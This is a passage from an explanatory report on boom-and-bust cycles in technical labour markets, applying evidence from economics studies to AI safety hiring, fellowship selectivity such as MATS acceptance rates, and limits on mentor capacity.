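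A fall in applications after a boom therefore does not prove that anyone misjudged the market or lost interest in the subject. It can still do damage, because a field that takes in few people for ten years will later have few people with ten years of experience, even if its total headcount never looks low.

### Doctoral students

Most AI safety research leads have a doctorate, so how doctoral students behave matters more here than how engineering undergraduates do. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) studied US biomedical science from 1999 to 2010, when the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, grew rapidly and then stagnated.

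For each year, they compared the number of new full-time graduate students with the number of new bachelor's graduates in biology or chemistry. They then tested whether enrollment followed biomedical scientists' pay in that year or their pay six years later, when a typical student would finish. They measured this pay relative to other jobs that biology and chemistry graduates take. Because enrollment and pay can affect each other, they used drug companies' earlier research spending to identify changes in pay that came from employers' demand.

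Enrollment rose about 3.4 percent when current relative pay rose 1 percent, but had no detectable relationship with pay six years later. This is what we would expect if students had myopic expectations about pay. The response is close in size to Ryoo and Rosen's estimates for engineers, which ranged from 2.5 to 4.5.

The result rests on only eight yearly observations, and the margin of error around 3.4 runs from almost zero to more than 6. Foresight is also hard to detect in this period, because students who started in 2002 would have had to predict both the NIH budget of 2008 and the financial crisis. Rational forecasts are right on average over many years, and eight years with two large surprises are too few to show whether students' forecasts were rational. There is reasonable evidence that students respond to current conditions, but only weak evidence that they ignore the future.

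Blume-Kohout and Clack also estimated that a workforce 10 percent larger lowers pay by 7.5 percent. In the simple cobweb model, their two estimates would make each swing about two and a half times as large as the last (3.4 × 0.75). Nothing like that happened, because most scientists stay in the field from one year to the next. On average, about 20,400 students entered each year, while about 280,600 people worked in biomedical occupations. A 1 percent rise in pay would attract roughly 700 more students. Even if all of them finished and stayed, they would add only a quarter of a percent to the workforce and lower pay by about 0.2 percent.

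The danger comes from the length of the training, because six years' worth of students can enter before the first of them affects pay. If each of those intakes has 700 extra people, together they could lower pay by about 1.1 percent, slightly more than the rise that attracted them. The effect is probably smaller, since many who start never finish a doctorate. But the calculation shows why a market can look healthy throughout a boom and then deteriorate within a few years.

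Money for students had an even clearer effect than pay. Each additional NIH-funded student was associated with about one additional new student in the same year. But six years later, the extra funding did not produce extra doctorates. A 1 percent rise in the share of students with NIH funding was associated with almost 2 percent fewer completions relative to the number who had entered, though that estimate uses only five yearly observations. Possible explanations include universities admitting weaker students or more students leaving with a master's degree.

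Participants in the National Academies workshop recognized that funding graduate students through research grants can produce too many researchers. The grants pay for students because laboratories need their labor, whether or not there will be jobs for them once they have doctorates. An undergraduate engineering school has no comparable reason to admit more students than the job market can absorb.

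They gave other reasons to expect doctoral markets to behave differently from Ryoo and Rosen's model. Predicting pay seven years into a career is much harder than predicting a starting salary. Students most need to know when demand will turn, but the data reveal a turning point only years afterward. Students may also overestimate their own chances of a breakthrough or a permanent post, and so enroll even when they know that typical pay is low. And many new graduates, including more than 80 percent of new PhDs in the biological sciences, went into temporary research jobs called postdocs. Employers can hire from this pool of trained people when demand rises, but otherwise postdocs are left waiting for permanent jobs.

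### Petroleum engineering, a newer test

Petroleum engineering, a small profession, provides a more recent test from the oil boom of the 2000s. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, report that starting pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $74,000 in 2008 to $99,000 in 2013. The number of bachelor's degrees in the field rose from 252 in 2003 to more than five times that in 2015. Then oil prices collapsed, and the share of new graduates who had found jobs in oil and gas fell from 95 percent in 2014 to two-thirds in 2015.

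The collapse in oil prices came from outside the profession, so this was not a pure cobweb, in which the graduates themselves bring pay down. But even before prices fell, there were signs that too many students were enrolling. First-year enrollment rose 55 percent between fall 2011 and fall 2012. In 2013 the head of Texas A&M's petroleum engineering department and a predecessor warned publicly that jobs might not grow as fast as the number of graduates. Students kept enrolling even after oil prices had collapsed. In fall 2015 Mississippi State's revived programme expected 25 students and enrolled 67.

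Professional forecasters did no better. From 2002 to 2008, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that employment of petroleum engineers would shrink, but it grew. In its 2014–15 careers handbook, the bureau predicted 26 percent growth over ten years, then cut the figure to 10 percent in the next edition. Government statisticians seem to have extrapolated from recent conditions, so it is understandable that 18-year-olds did too.

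Lynn and colleagues calculated that employment rose 2.4 to 5.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in earnings, depending on the data source. They suggest the response was so large partly because the profession is small, so a modest number of newcomers is a large percentage increase.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people can be right on average and still produce large swings. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses data from an experiment in which 36 participants, mostly undergraduates, forecast the next price in a cobweb market. The average price was often close to the level rational expectations would produce, but prices varied much more than the theory predicts. A large profession might withstand such swings, but a small one could lose much of its next generation in a single bad year.

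### What fits AI safety

Engineers and fellows can enter AI safety within a year, so a shortage of them should correct itself quickly and with little overshoot, as in the example with fast switching. Research leads take much longer to train, so a shortage of leads can last long enough to attract too many people, most of whom will have committed themselves before anyone knows how many leads the field will want.

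AI safety is more volatile than other professions because its intake is large relative to its workforce. New biomedical graduate students equalled about 7 percent of the biomedical workforce each year. In AI safety, the fellows of 2026 outnumber everyone McAleese counted in the field a year earlier. Many fellows will not stay, and some already have safety jobs, but newcomers could still change the size of the workforce within a year or two. The simple cobweb model, which assumes a newly chosen workforce in every period, is therefore a better approximation for AI safety than for engineering.

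Pay is a less reliable signal because nonprofits and fellowships pay much of their staff from grants and may not cut salaries when applications double. A surplus then shows up as rejections. In the worked example, suppose grants hold pay at 120 when the 1,288 people arrive. Employers hire 1,160 of them and reject 128. A newcomer who multiplies the pay by the chance of being hired would value the field at about 108, almost the same as the 107.2 that falling pay produced. Changes in acceptance rates can therefore drive the cycle even if pay stays the same. Similarly, Blume-Kohout and Clack found that growth in the number of jobs when students enrolled predicted how many would finish their doctorates, while pay did not.

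Many people also enter AI safety because they think the work is important. If they care less about pay, d is smaller and the swings that pay causes should be smaller too. But the news can raise or lower thousands of people's sense of urgency at the same time. That sense of urgency may also keep people applying long after the jobs have run out, as biomedical students did, which would make a glut last longer. There appears to be no published estimate of how applications to AI safety respond to pay, job openings or public alarm, so nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

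AI safety has so few large employers and funders that a student has to guess the plans of particular organizations, which no amount of public data on pay would reveal. In a market with thousands of employers, by contrast, one firm's hiring freeze matters little and forecasting errors partly cancel out.

AI itself could also cause a glut, even if students forecast one another's choices perfectly. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models education planners who teach more of a skill because AI makes it easier to teach, but don't foresee that AI will later lower the pay for that skill. In the cobweb model, this is a fall in *a* while people are still training.

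Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidize technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than the people in it. That is a strong objection for engineering as a whole, as the petroleum forecasts illustrate. It is weaker in AI safety, because the organizations that pay for training often decide how many jobs there will be. A funder that knows its grant budget for the next three years has information about future demand that applicants can't work out themselves. If it published that budget, applicants could forecast demand better than they can from current pay.

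## Does it pay to enter a technical field during its boom?

Average salaries don't show how much a degree would raise a particular student's salary. Suppose science graduates earn $80,000 on average and humanities graduates earn $50,000. If the science graduates would have earned $60,000 with humanities degrees, their science degrees account for $20,000 of the $30,000 gap. The other $10,000 is selection bias, which comes from differences between the people who chose each subject.

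The returns to a field also depend on what the student would otherwise have studied. Science may pay much more than teaching but no more than engineering, so a student choosing between science and engineering learns little from the average return to a science degree.

### Norway's admission cutoffs

Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad (2014) avoided both problems in *Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection* by studying Norwegian applicants, who rank up to fifteen courses. A central organization scores applicants on their school grades and offers places to the highest scorers first. Nobody knows the cutoffs in advance, so applicants who just reach one are very similar to those who just miss it. The rankings also show what each applicant would have studied instead.

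Among about 50,000 applicants, crossing a cutoff raised the share who completed a degree in their preferred field from 46 to 62 percent. The increase is only 16 percentage points because some people turn down their offer or drop out, and others miss the cutoff but get in later. Any change in earnings at the cutoff therefore comes from the minority whose field changed. For example, if average annual earnings rose by $3,000 at the cutoff, the preferred degree would have raised that minority's earnings by about $19,000 a year ($3,000 divided by 0.16).

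The economists measured earnings eight years after application:

| First choice | Second choice | Gain in yearly earnings from completing the first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | Humanities | $53,700 |
| Science | Teaching | $38,600 |
| Science | Engineering | −$2,200 |
| Science | Business | −$4,900 |
| Business | Science | $58,000 |
| Engineering | Science | $52,400 |

The estimates are imprecise. The true gain from science over humanities could plausibly be anywhere from about $18,000 to $90,000, and the two small losses are indistinguishable from zero. Even so, people who preferred business to science earned far more in business, while people who preferred science to business earned about the same in either. Students seem to know something about where they will do well, so people drawn into a field by a boom or a scholarship may not get the same returns as those who already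 wanted to enter it.

Kirkebøen and colleagues also simulated adding 100 places in science. The people admitted would together earn only about $19,400 more a year, and the people who took the places they left in other fields would together earn $46,100 more. That is about $655 a year per new place, far less than the gaps in the table. Many of the extra science students would otherwise have studied something that paid just as well, and some would not finish the science degree.

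### French workers who joined the internet boom

Eight years after applying, most of the Norwegians had been working for only a few years. *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026) covers a longer period for high-skill workers who joined the information and communication technology sector during the late-1990s boom. An earlier version, *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), sets out the tests in detail, using French payroll records from 1994 to 2015.

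The sector's share of new skilled workers rose from about 17 percent in 1996 to 31 percent in 1999, then fell to 19 percent by 2004. Older workers hardly moved. The economists compared people who started in the sector between 1998 and 2001 with people of the same age, sex and broad occupation who started elsewhere in the same years.

The technology workers earned about 5 percent more at first, but 2.5 percent less by 2006 and 6 percent less by 2015. Their total discounted earnings up to 2015 were about 4 percent lower, a loss of roughly €18,000. Hombert's summary of the current version also puts the long-run gap at 6 percent.

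Joining a successful company didn't reduce the shortfall, which was just as large among people who started at firms whose sales grew by more than 40 percent over the next five years. It was slightly larger at French subsidiaries of American companies. Pay growth was lower by a similar amount among people whose pay rose fastest and those whose pay rose slowest, so a few big winners did not make up for many losers.

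### Why their pay fell behind

The boom might have attracted weaker workers, whose pay fell once employers could be choosier. The sector might also have stayed depressed after the crash. To test these explanations, Hombert and Matray looked at people who entered just before and just after the boom.

| Year of first job | Pay gap with other sectors at entry | Pay gap in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994–1996 | About zero | −6.2% |
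| 1998–2001 | +4.6% | −6.2% |
| 2003–2005 | −2.2% | About zero |

People who started in 1994–1996 had chosen technology before the boom, so the boom can't have drawn them in, yet they ended up as far behind as those who started during it. People who started in the same sector in 2003–2005, after the crash, caught up with their peers in other sectors, which they probably wouldn't have done if demand had stayed low.

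Job losses don't explain the gap either. Workers from the boom years were more likely to move to a lower-paid job early on, but this accounted for less than one point of the 10.5-point shortfall in pay growth. Even those still with their first employer in 2015 had fallen 8 points behind comparable workers elsewhere. Workers from the boom years were also no less likely to become managers than technology workers who started later.

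Hombert and Matray conclude that the workers' technical skills went out of date. Among people who started in the booming sector, those in scientific and engineering jobs fell behind, while those in management and business jobs did not. The shortfall was also larger at firms with a higher share of technical staff.

This is good evidence, but it is less direct than the evidence from Norway's cutoffs. These workers weren't randomly assigned to technology, and their skills weren't measured. The payroll data also exclude people who move abroad, so the high earnings of a French engineer in California would be missing. Comparing cohorts makes obsolete skills the most likely explanation, but it can't rule out every other difference between people who chose technology and people who didn't.

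The 2026 version adds that financing during the boom went disproportionately to firms whose workers later lost the most productivity. A firm's funding was therefore a poor guide to whether a job there would teach lasting skills.

### Superstar firms and crowded majors

The French workers started their jobs during the boom, but students who choose a subject during a boom graduate a few years later and may miss the high starting pay. *Superstar Firms and College Major Choice* (Choi, Lou and Mukherjee, 2026) studies what happens to American students who choose a science or engineering major after a few companies in a related industry have done spectacularly well.

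They measured superstars by the skewness of stock returns, which is high when a few firms do far better than the rest. For example, if ten firms each gain 10 percent, their average return is the same as if one doubles and the other nine stay flat, but only the second case has a superstar. They calculated skewness from three to seven years before graduation, when students were choosing a major, and controlled for the industry's average return, volatility and past pay.

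The working-paper version, *The Effect of Superstar Firms on College Major Choice* (2018), reports what followed a one-standard-deviation rise in skewness (a fairly large but not unusual change):

- The number of graduates in related majors rose 10.1 percent.
- Real entry-level pay in the industry fell 1.1 percent when they graduated, while the number of entry-level jobs didn't measurably change.
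- About twenty years after college, graduates' pay was still 0.9 percent lower.

Pay fell and employment did not rise, which suggests that more people were competing for the same work, much as in the cobweb cycle. If students had correctly foreseen better jobs, pay or employment should have risen. Pay fell less for majors whose graduates could work in many industries.

A more unusual test used the television series *Law & Order*. Higher viewership was followed by more people taking the law school admission test, more law graduates, and a 2.6 percent fall in new lawyers' pay. A television drama has little effect on how many lawyers firms need, so this is a good way to isolate the effect of student interest. But the test covers only one series and one profession, and pay fell six to ten years after the viewing, so a recession could explain part of the fall.

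These results are compatible with the French ones. People who can already do the work when a boom begins may earn a premium, while people who start training then may graduate into a crowded market. In AI safety, the first group includes experienced engineers who can move within months, and the second includes people starting a doctorate. Public attention could also attract students without creating jobs, as the television series seems to have done. The Anthropic resignation post of September 2026 was widely read but did not fund any research positions.

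### How fast technical skills lose value

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared the skills that American employers requested in online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 percent of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with fewer than 20 percent in education, law and social services. About 16 percent of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill, such as Adobe Flash, that was obsolete by 2019.

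Their model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker's earnings in year t are:

w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

Here w is the career's base pay rate, H is what the worker learned in school, a is how much they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the work that is new each year. Suppose w is 1 and two people each learn 8 units a year. One starts with 100 units in a career where 1 percent of the work is new each year, and the other starts with 120 in a career where 3 percent is new. The second person earns 20 percent more at first, but after ten years earns about 147, while the first earns about 163.

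American earnings broadly fit this pattern. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, Deming and Noray found that the earnings advantage of applied science and engineering degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work. The degrees still paid off in the long run, but less than starting salaries suggest.

The most able graduates were also the most likely to leave. People who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to work in science and technology at age 24, but no more likely by age 40. In the model, this happens because fast learners gain more in careers where their learning accumulates. If AI safety works the same way, it could lose its best researchers even while funding is growing.

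An obsolete tool doesn't have to damage a career, though. Deming and Noray cite research by Horton and Tambe on what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers quickly learned other skills, so their wages did not suffer.

### Would better information help?

*Major Malfunction* (Conlon, 2021), a field experiment at a large state university, found that undergraduates were badly misinformed about average salaries in different majors and usually guessed too low. Giving them the correct figures shifted their choices of major by nine percentage points.

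Students also misjudge which jobs a major leads to. In *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, Conlon and Patel found that American freshmen greatly overestimated how often a major leads to its best-known job, such as journalism for journalism majors. Correcting these beliefs changed which majors they intended to choose. The effect was strongest for majors where the well-known job is rare and the alternatives pay badly.

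Applicants to AI safety fellowships could easily make the same mistake, because the former fellows they hear about are the ones who became researchers. A programme could correct it by publishing what every member of a cohort was doing two or three years later, including those who left the field.

Information about earnings has less effect when people also care about other things. Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, asked students what they expected to earn, showed them the true figures for the population, and asked again. The students revised their beliefs sensibly. Expected earnings and ability influenced their choice of major, but differences in taste mattered most.

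Accurate figures on today's pay could even make a glut worse, if every student saw the same high salary and responded to it.

### What a newcomer to AI safety should learn

In the HEC Stories interview *Tech, a Profession Without a Future?*, Hombert said that fundamental knowledge loses value more slowly than specialized knowledge. He recommended understanding the theory behind machine-learning algorithms rather than becoming an expert in one piece of software that runs them.

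Most kinds of AI safety work involve some skills that would be useful elsewhere and some that may last only as long as a method or a generation of models:

| Area | Likely to keep its value | Likely to go out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics | Estimating uncertainty and choosing a sample | Knowing the quirks of one benchmark |
| Software | Designing, testing and debugging large systems | Mastering one library or one company's internal tools |
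| Experimental design | Choosing controls and ruling out other explanations | Prompts that draw out a behavior in one model |
| Interpretability | Linear algebra and testing causal hypotheses | A technique that works on only one type of model |
| Writing | Explaining a technical result to an official | Detailed knowledge of one company's safety policy |

This division is a judgment, and the evidence for it is uneven. On Deming and Noray's measure of how fast job skills change, computer science majors score 4.06, the highest of any major, while mathematics and statistics majors score 2.85, slightly below the average job. Part of the difference is that mathematics graduates go into many kinds of work, but mathematical occupations also score well below computer occupations, at 3.51 compared with 4.80. The case for experimental design and writing is mostly that many other jobs use them.

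Software is the hardest skill on the list to classify because it is the most widely marketable but also changes the fastest, and AI systems now write much of the code. The ability to judge whether a program does what an experiment needs will probably stay useful longer than fluency in a particular language.

Newcomers need specialized skills as well as general ones, because mentors and employers need people who can contribute to current projects. The French technology workers initially earned more because firms wanted what they knew. A fellow could choose a project that uses a current method but also teaches something broader. For example, someone who spends three months testing whether an interpretability technique explains a model's behavior learns how to test a causal claim, even if researchers later abandon the technique.

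General skills also add to the field's durable capacity, provided that some of the people who use them to find other work later return.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Many people enter AI safety to reduce a danger, and they may gladly accept earning 6 percent less fifteen years later. Their salaries are also a poor measure of how much good their research does, because most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to people who never pay for the work.

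Skill obsolescence still matters to researchers who chose the field for its effects. Hombert and Matray interpret the fall in relative pay as a fall in productivity, so a safety researcher whose knowledge goes out of date might also become less useful. That would matter more to these researchers than the lost pay.

The French study also compared technology workers with people outside technology. This comparison is more relevant to someone deciding between AI safety and a slower-changing career such as teaching. Many AI safety researchers would otherwise be building AI systems or working elsewhere in software, where their skills could go out of date just as quickly. For them, choosing safety may add little or no risk of obsolescence, though it could still affect their pay.

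A career that looks poor after fifteen years may still have been the right choice if the most important work had to happen in the first five. A person who expects dangerous AI systems soon has good reason to learn whatever current projects need, even if those skills will be worthless by 2035. Someone who expects the problem to last for decades should put more time into skills that will stay useful through several generations of models.

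## Is AI safety short of researchers or short of places for them?

AI safety employers say they can't find the people they need, yet the field's fellowships turn away almost everyone who applies. Both can be true if employers want experienced researchers and most applicants are beginners. But fellowships also reject people for reasons other than a lack of places, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that good candidates outnumber the places.

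### How selective the fellowships are

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of material on hiring in the field. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 and wrote that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

The total is a forecast from the spring, and it may count people twice if they do two fellowships. It also covers programmes of very different sizes and lengths. Kairos expected 500 or more participants in each round of SPAR, so two rounds could make up almost half of the total.

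The 3 percent figure is less certain because it comes from Żurek's research, which she had not yet published. Individual reports suggest rates this low occur. In a comment on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, a rejected applicant reported hearing of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places, a rate of about 1 percent.

Acceptance rates are also calculated per application, not per person. Someone who applied to five programmes that each accept 3 percent would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. In practice the decisions are correlated, because strong applicants tend to get several offers and weak ones none.

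Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. At those programmes, extra places would not help unless selectors lowered their standards or got better at spotting good applicants.

### Who gets into MATS

MATS has published the most detailed figures on selection. In summer 2026, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the rest. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The highest scorers could apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

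| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentor stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% |

All rows except the last come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The last row, the number who accepted, comes from MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), which gives 1,059 people at the mentor stage instead of 804. MATS's general description of the process gives about 600 for that stage, which may refer only to experimental research, where 638 people reached it.

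Two-thirds of the applicants who received no offer were cut before a mentor saw their applications. MATS made this cut to leave few enough applications for mentors to realistically review. It probably lost some good people, but not many, since mentors almost never ranked the lowest scorers even among the applicants who reached them.

The best evidence of too few places is that mentors ranked 63 people who got no offer. Admitting them would have increased the number of offers by half. MATS (2026) gives its autumn fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, for ten weeks. At those rates, funding the 63 would have cost about $1.9 million, plus housing and staff. The number of suitable people could be higher, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a twentieth candidate.

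MATS was much easier to get into a few years ago. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7 percent. The 5.7 percent acceptance rate for 2026 is a share of completed applications, so it is probably more comparable to the 7 percent figure than to the 4.3 percent one.

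MATS has been growing, but applications to it have grown faster. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year so that it can admit more people.

Some of the rejections are bad luck. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three earlier cohorts, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. A coding test predicted ratings especially poorly. In three cohorts, people who scored higher on it were more likely to get in, but mentors rated them no better (MATS, 2026).

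These comparisons make selection look worse than it is because they include only people who got in, who already resemble one another. Applications could separate strong candidates from weak ones quite well across the whole pool and still be nearly useless for choosing among the best hundred. Each comparison also includes fewer than 70 fellows.

It is harder to tell whether MATS could expand without lowering its standards. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, but mentors may judge fellows against one another. A reader who replied to Kidd thought the typical fellow had become worse and that half of fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed and said mentors increasingly want people good at running experiments.

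### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The people Teichman interviewed for MATS described a shortage of senior supervisors. Employers respond by choosing people who can work independently from the start.

Suppose a research lead has ten hours a week for supervision. A beginner needs five of those hours and an experienced researcher needs one. Hiring the beginner uses time that could have gone to five experienced researchers, so the lead may turn the beginner down even if a donor offers to pay the whole salary.

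Unlike in the cobweb model, lower pay won't clear a surplus of beginners, because a beginner who offers to work for less still needs the five hours.

Employers also have a reason to leave training to others. An organization may spend two years teaching someone to run projects, then lose that person to a company that pays more. Although the field gains a research lead, the organization no longer has the person it trained.

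Some interviewees told MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision, so they wanted longer trials. Others wanted four-week trials so they could try out four or five times as many people. A standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor might help both groups, since employers already trust the judgment of researchers they know.

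Supervision is not the only limit. Some large organizations had people with time to supervise, but could not get approval for new positions.

The interviews are useful evidence but not a survey. MATS chose the organizations, reported general impressions, and spoke to relatively few people in governance. It also runs a fellowship, so it benefits if employers see fellowships as the best way to find staff. Żurek reaches much the same conclusion about senior researchers, but she warns that her review relies heavily on MATS material, so it is only partly independent.

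Figures from MATS seem to contradict the claim that supervisors are scarce. *MATS mentor selection*, by Filan and Kidd, reports that 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80 fellows. By winter 2026, MATS was accepting 27 percent of mentor applicants. Kidd estimates that mentor applications are growing by 50 percent a year, while the number of researchers working in the field is growing by 25 percent.

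Some of those applicants may not be good mentors. MATS asked outside advisers to rate them, then accepted everyone who scored at least 7 out of 10 and only some of those between 5 and 7. Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than employing someone, because MATS pays the fellow, its research managers help, and the arrangement can end after about three months. An employer has to pay a salary and provide supervision for years. So the field seems to have plenty of people willing to mentor for a summer but too few supervised jobs for fellows to move into afterwards.

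### A model of mentor capacity

Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced researchers can supervise well at one time. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how it limits growth.

In a hypothetical field, 200 senior researchers each supervise two juniors for four years. Half of the 400 juniors then become seniors, and the other half leave, along with a fifth of the original seniors. The field now has 160 + 200 = 360 seniors, which is growth of about 16 percent a year.

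That is fast for a profession, but 400 junior places over four years is only about 100 a year. If 2,000 fellows finished each year and all wanted one of these jobs, about one in twenty would get one.

In general, if each senior supervises m juniors, a share p of them become seniors, and a share x of the existing seniors leave, then over one training period of T years the number of seniors is multiplied by:

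1 − x + mp

Yearly growth is (1 − x + mp)^(1/T) − 1. In the example, 1 − 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, and the fourth root of 1.8 is about 1.16, so yearly growth is about 16%.

The table changes one thing at a time. Most rows double or halve a number, so that the comparison is fair.

| Change | Seniors after four years | Yearly growth | Junior places a year at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 360 | 16% | 100 |
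| Half as many seniors leave | 380 | 17% | 100 |
| 20 experienced outsiders join each year | 440 | 22% | 100 |
| Each senior supervises four juniors | 560 | 29% | 200 |
| Every junior becomes a senior | 560 | 29% | 100 |
| Training takes two years | about 720 | 38% | 200 |

Shorter training raises growth the most, because new seniors start supervising others sooner. The row assumes that seniors leave at the same yearly rate and that half of the juniors still succeed. Shorter training could be worthwhile even with a much lower success rate, which would have to drop from 50 to about 22 percent before growth fell back to 16 percent.

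Giving each senior more juniors is riskier. If each senior supervised three juniors instead of two and half still became seniors, growth would rise to 23 percent. But if seniors then had so little time for each junior that only a third succeeded, growth would stay at 16 percent, and 400 people instead of 200 would have failed to become seniors.

Keeping more of the senior researchers has little effect on growth in this model, partly because few of them leave. It would matter much more in a slump. If half of them left in four years, growth would fall to about 11 percent even if the rest of the system worked as well as before. It probably wouldn't, because the juniors they supervised would need new supervisors.

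The 20 outsiders a year are worth more than the table shows, because it doesn't count the juniors they would supervise. They are also the quickest to add, since they arrive already trained.

The model treats all seniors as equally good supervisors, which they are not, and leaves out both the research they give up while supervising and the doctoral students supervised by university professors. The field may have more than 200 seniors, but the number of places only grows in proportion, so 600 seniors would provide 300 junior places a year, still far fewer than the number of fellows.

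### Research managers, operations staff and policy experience

Research managers help researchers plan projects and keep them on schedule. Żurek lists them among the hardest people to find, and points out that a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. If research managers took over enough routine supervision for each senior to handle a third junior without loss of quality, growth in the model would rise from 16 to 23 percent. Some applicants who narrowly miss out on research jobs might do more good as research managers.

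Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, budgets and events. Organizations can usually hire people from outside the field for finance and legal work. Running a fellowship or managing researchers takes more knowledge of AI safety, and few senior staff have both that knowledge and management experience. Żurek bases this partly on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. Without a capable head of operations, an organization may be unable to take on more researchers even if it has the money.

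Openings in these roles often attract hundreds of applicants, but very few have what the organization wants. Żurek describes a choice between committed people with little experience and experienced people with little commitment to the cause. Most fellowships don't help, because they select for research ability.

Part of this shortage may come from looking in too few places. Żurek wrote that almost no groups of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. A reader objected that environmental, labor and religious movements have been building organizations for decades and employ tens of thousands of people to do it. Żurek replied that such people exist but share no professional community to recruit from. That makes them slower to find, but an organization willing to teach them the basics of AI safety would have far more candidates. MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders.

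AI governance lacks people with experience of how policy gets made. The people MATS interviewed had met technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies existed or how regulators worked. The interviewees thought reading could teach only part of this, and recommended placing people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

Policy jobs also have requirements that no fellowship can remove. Żurek explains that people usually have to live in Washington or Brussels, and that some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. She estimates that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance work and that several hundred fellows finish them each year. She is least sure about the governance part of her review because organizations publish little about whom they need.

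In the MATS figures, 17 of the 445 applicants who chose policy and strategy got offers, or 3.8 percent, compared with 6.4 percent of those who chose experimental research. Applicants could choose several areas, so the two groups overlap. But a shortage of experienced policy staff doesn't make it easy for a newcomer to get in.

### Are there skilled people outside the usual routes?

If the field's own programmes produce experienced people too slowly, employers could look elsewhere. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Coefficient Giving, tested this with consulting firms that do machine-learning work for clients.

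The researchers screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. These firms had about 3.27 million employees, most of whom did other work. To look for signs of machine-learning research skill in LinkedIn profiles, the researchers used keywords and language models, which they had first checked against 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. They then used a statistical model to combine the results into an estimate for each firm.

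Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills, almost twice McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers. The 80 percent confidence interval runs from 252 to 3,165.

The estimate is so uncertain because these researchers are very rare. In the hand-rated sample, the method found 79 percent of the researchers and wrongly flagged about 7 percent of everyone else. Among 3.27 million employees, that error rate would produce roughly 240,000 false matches, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the model corrects for them. The method also found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues attribute this to missing profile data and to assumptions that suited consulting firms.

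The figures for smaller firms are easier to believe. The 360 firms with fewer than 1,000 employees had about 560 of the estimated researchers, and skilled people made up a much larger share of their staff. An AI safety organization looking for help would do better to start with these firms than with a company of 100,000 employees.

The researchers also approached 97 companies about taking a practical test. More than half were not on their list of machine-learning consultancies. Twenty applied and eight took part. Each had three days to write a program that makes a model forget selected data in stages, and to fit it into an existing codebase.

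Three of the eight firms scored above 90 percent and earned a full recommendation for technical safety work. Two more earned a conditional one. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, although two firms did the test for free. The AI models tested on the same task in 2025 all failed, but today's models are far more capable.

This shows that capable teams exist outside AI safety, but not how common they are, because the eight firms volunteered and then passed an initial selection. With only eight firms, the true pass rate among similar firms could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. Three days on a well-defined task also can't show whether a team would choose a good research question.

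Even the very good firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the research. Hiring them would therefore still take some of a research lead's time. But consulting engineers who already know how to write and test code need very little training, so one lead could probably direct more of them than beginners. Consultants can also start within weeks, and a funder can end the contract without interrupting anyone's doctorate.

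### A glut of beginners during a shortage of leads

AI safety is probably short of both certain skills and places for beginners. Employers lack people who can lead projects, manage researchers or work with governments, and training programmes are producing more beginners than the field can take on.

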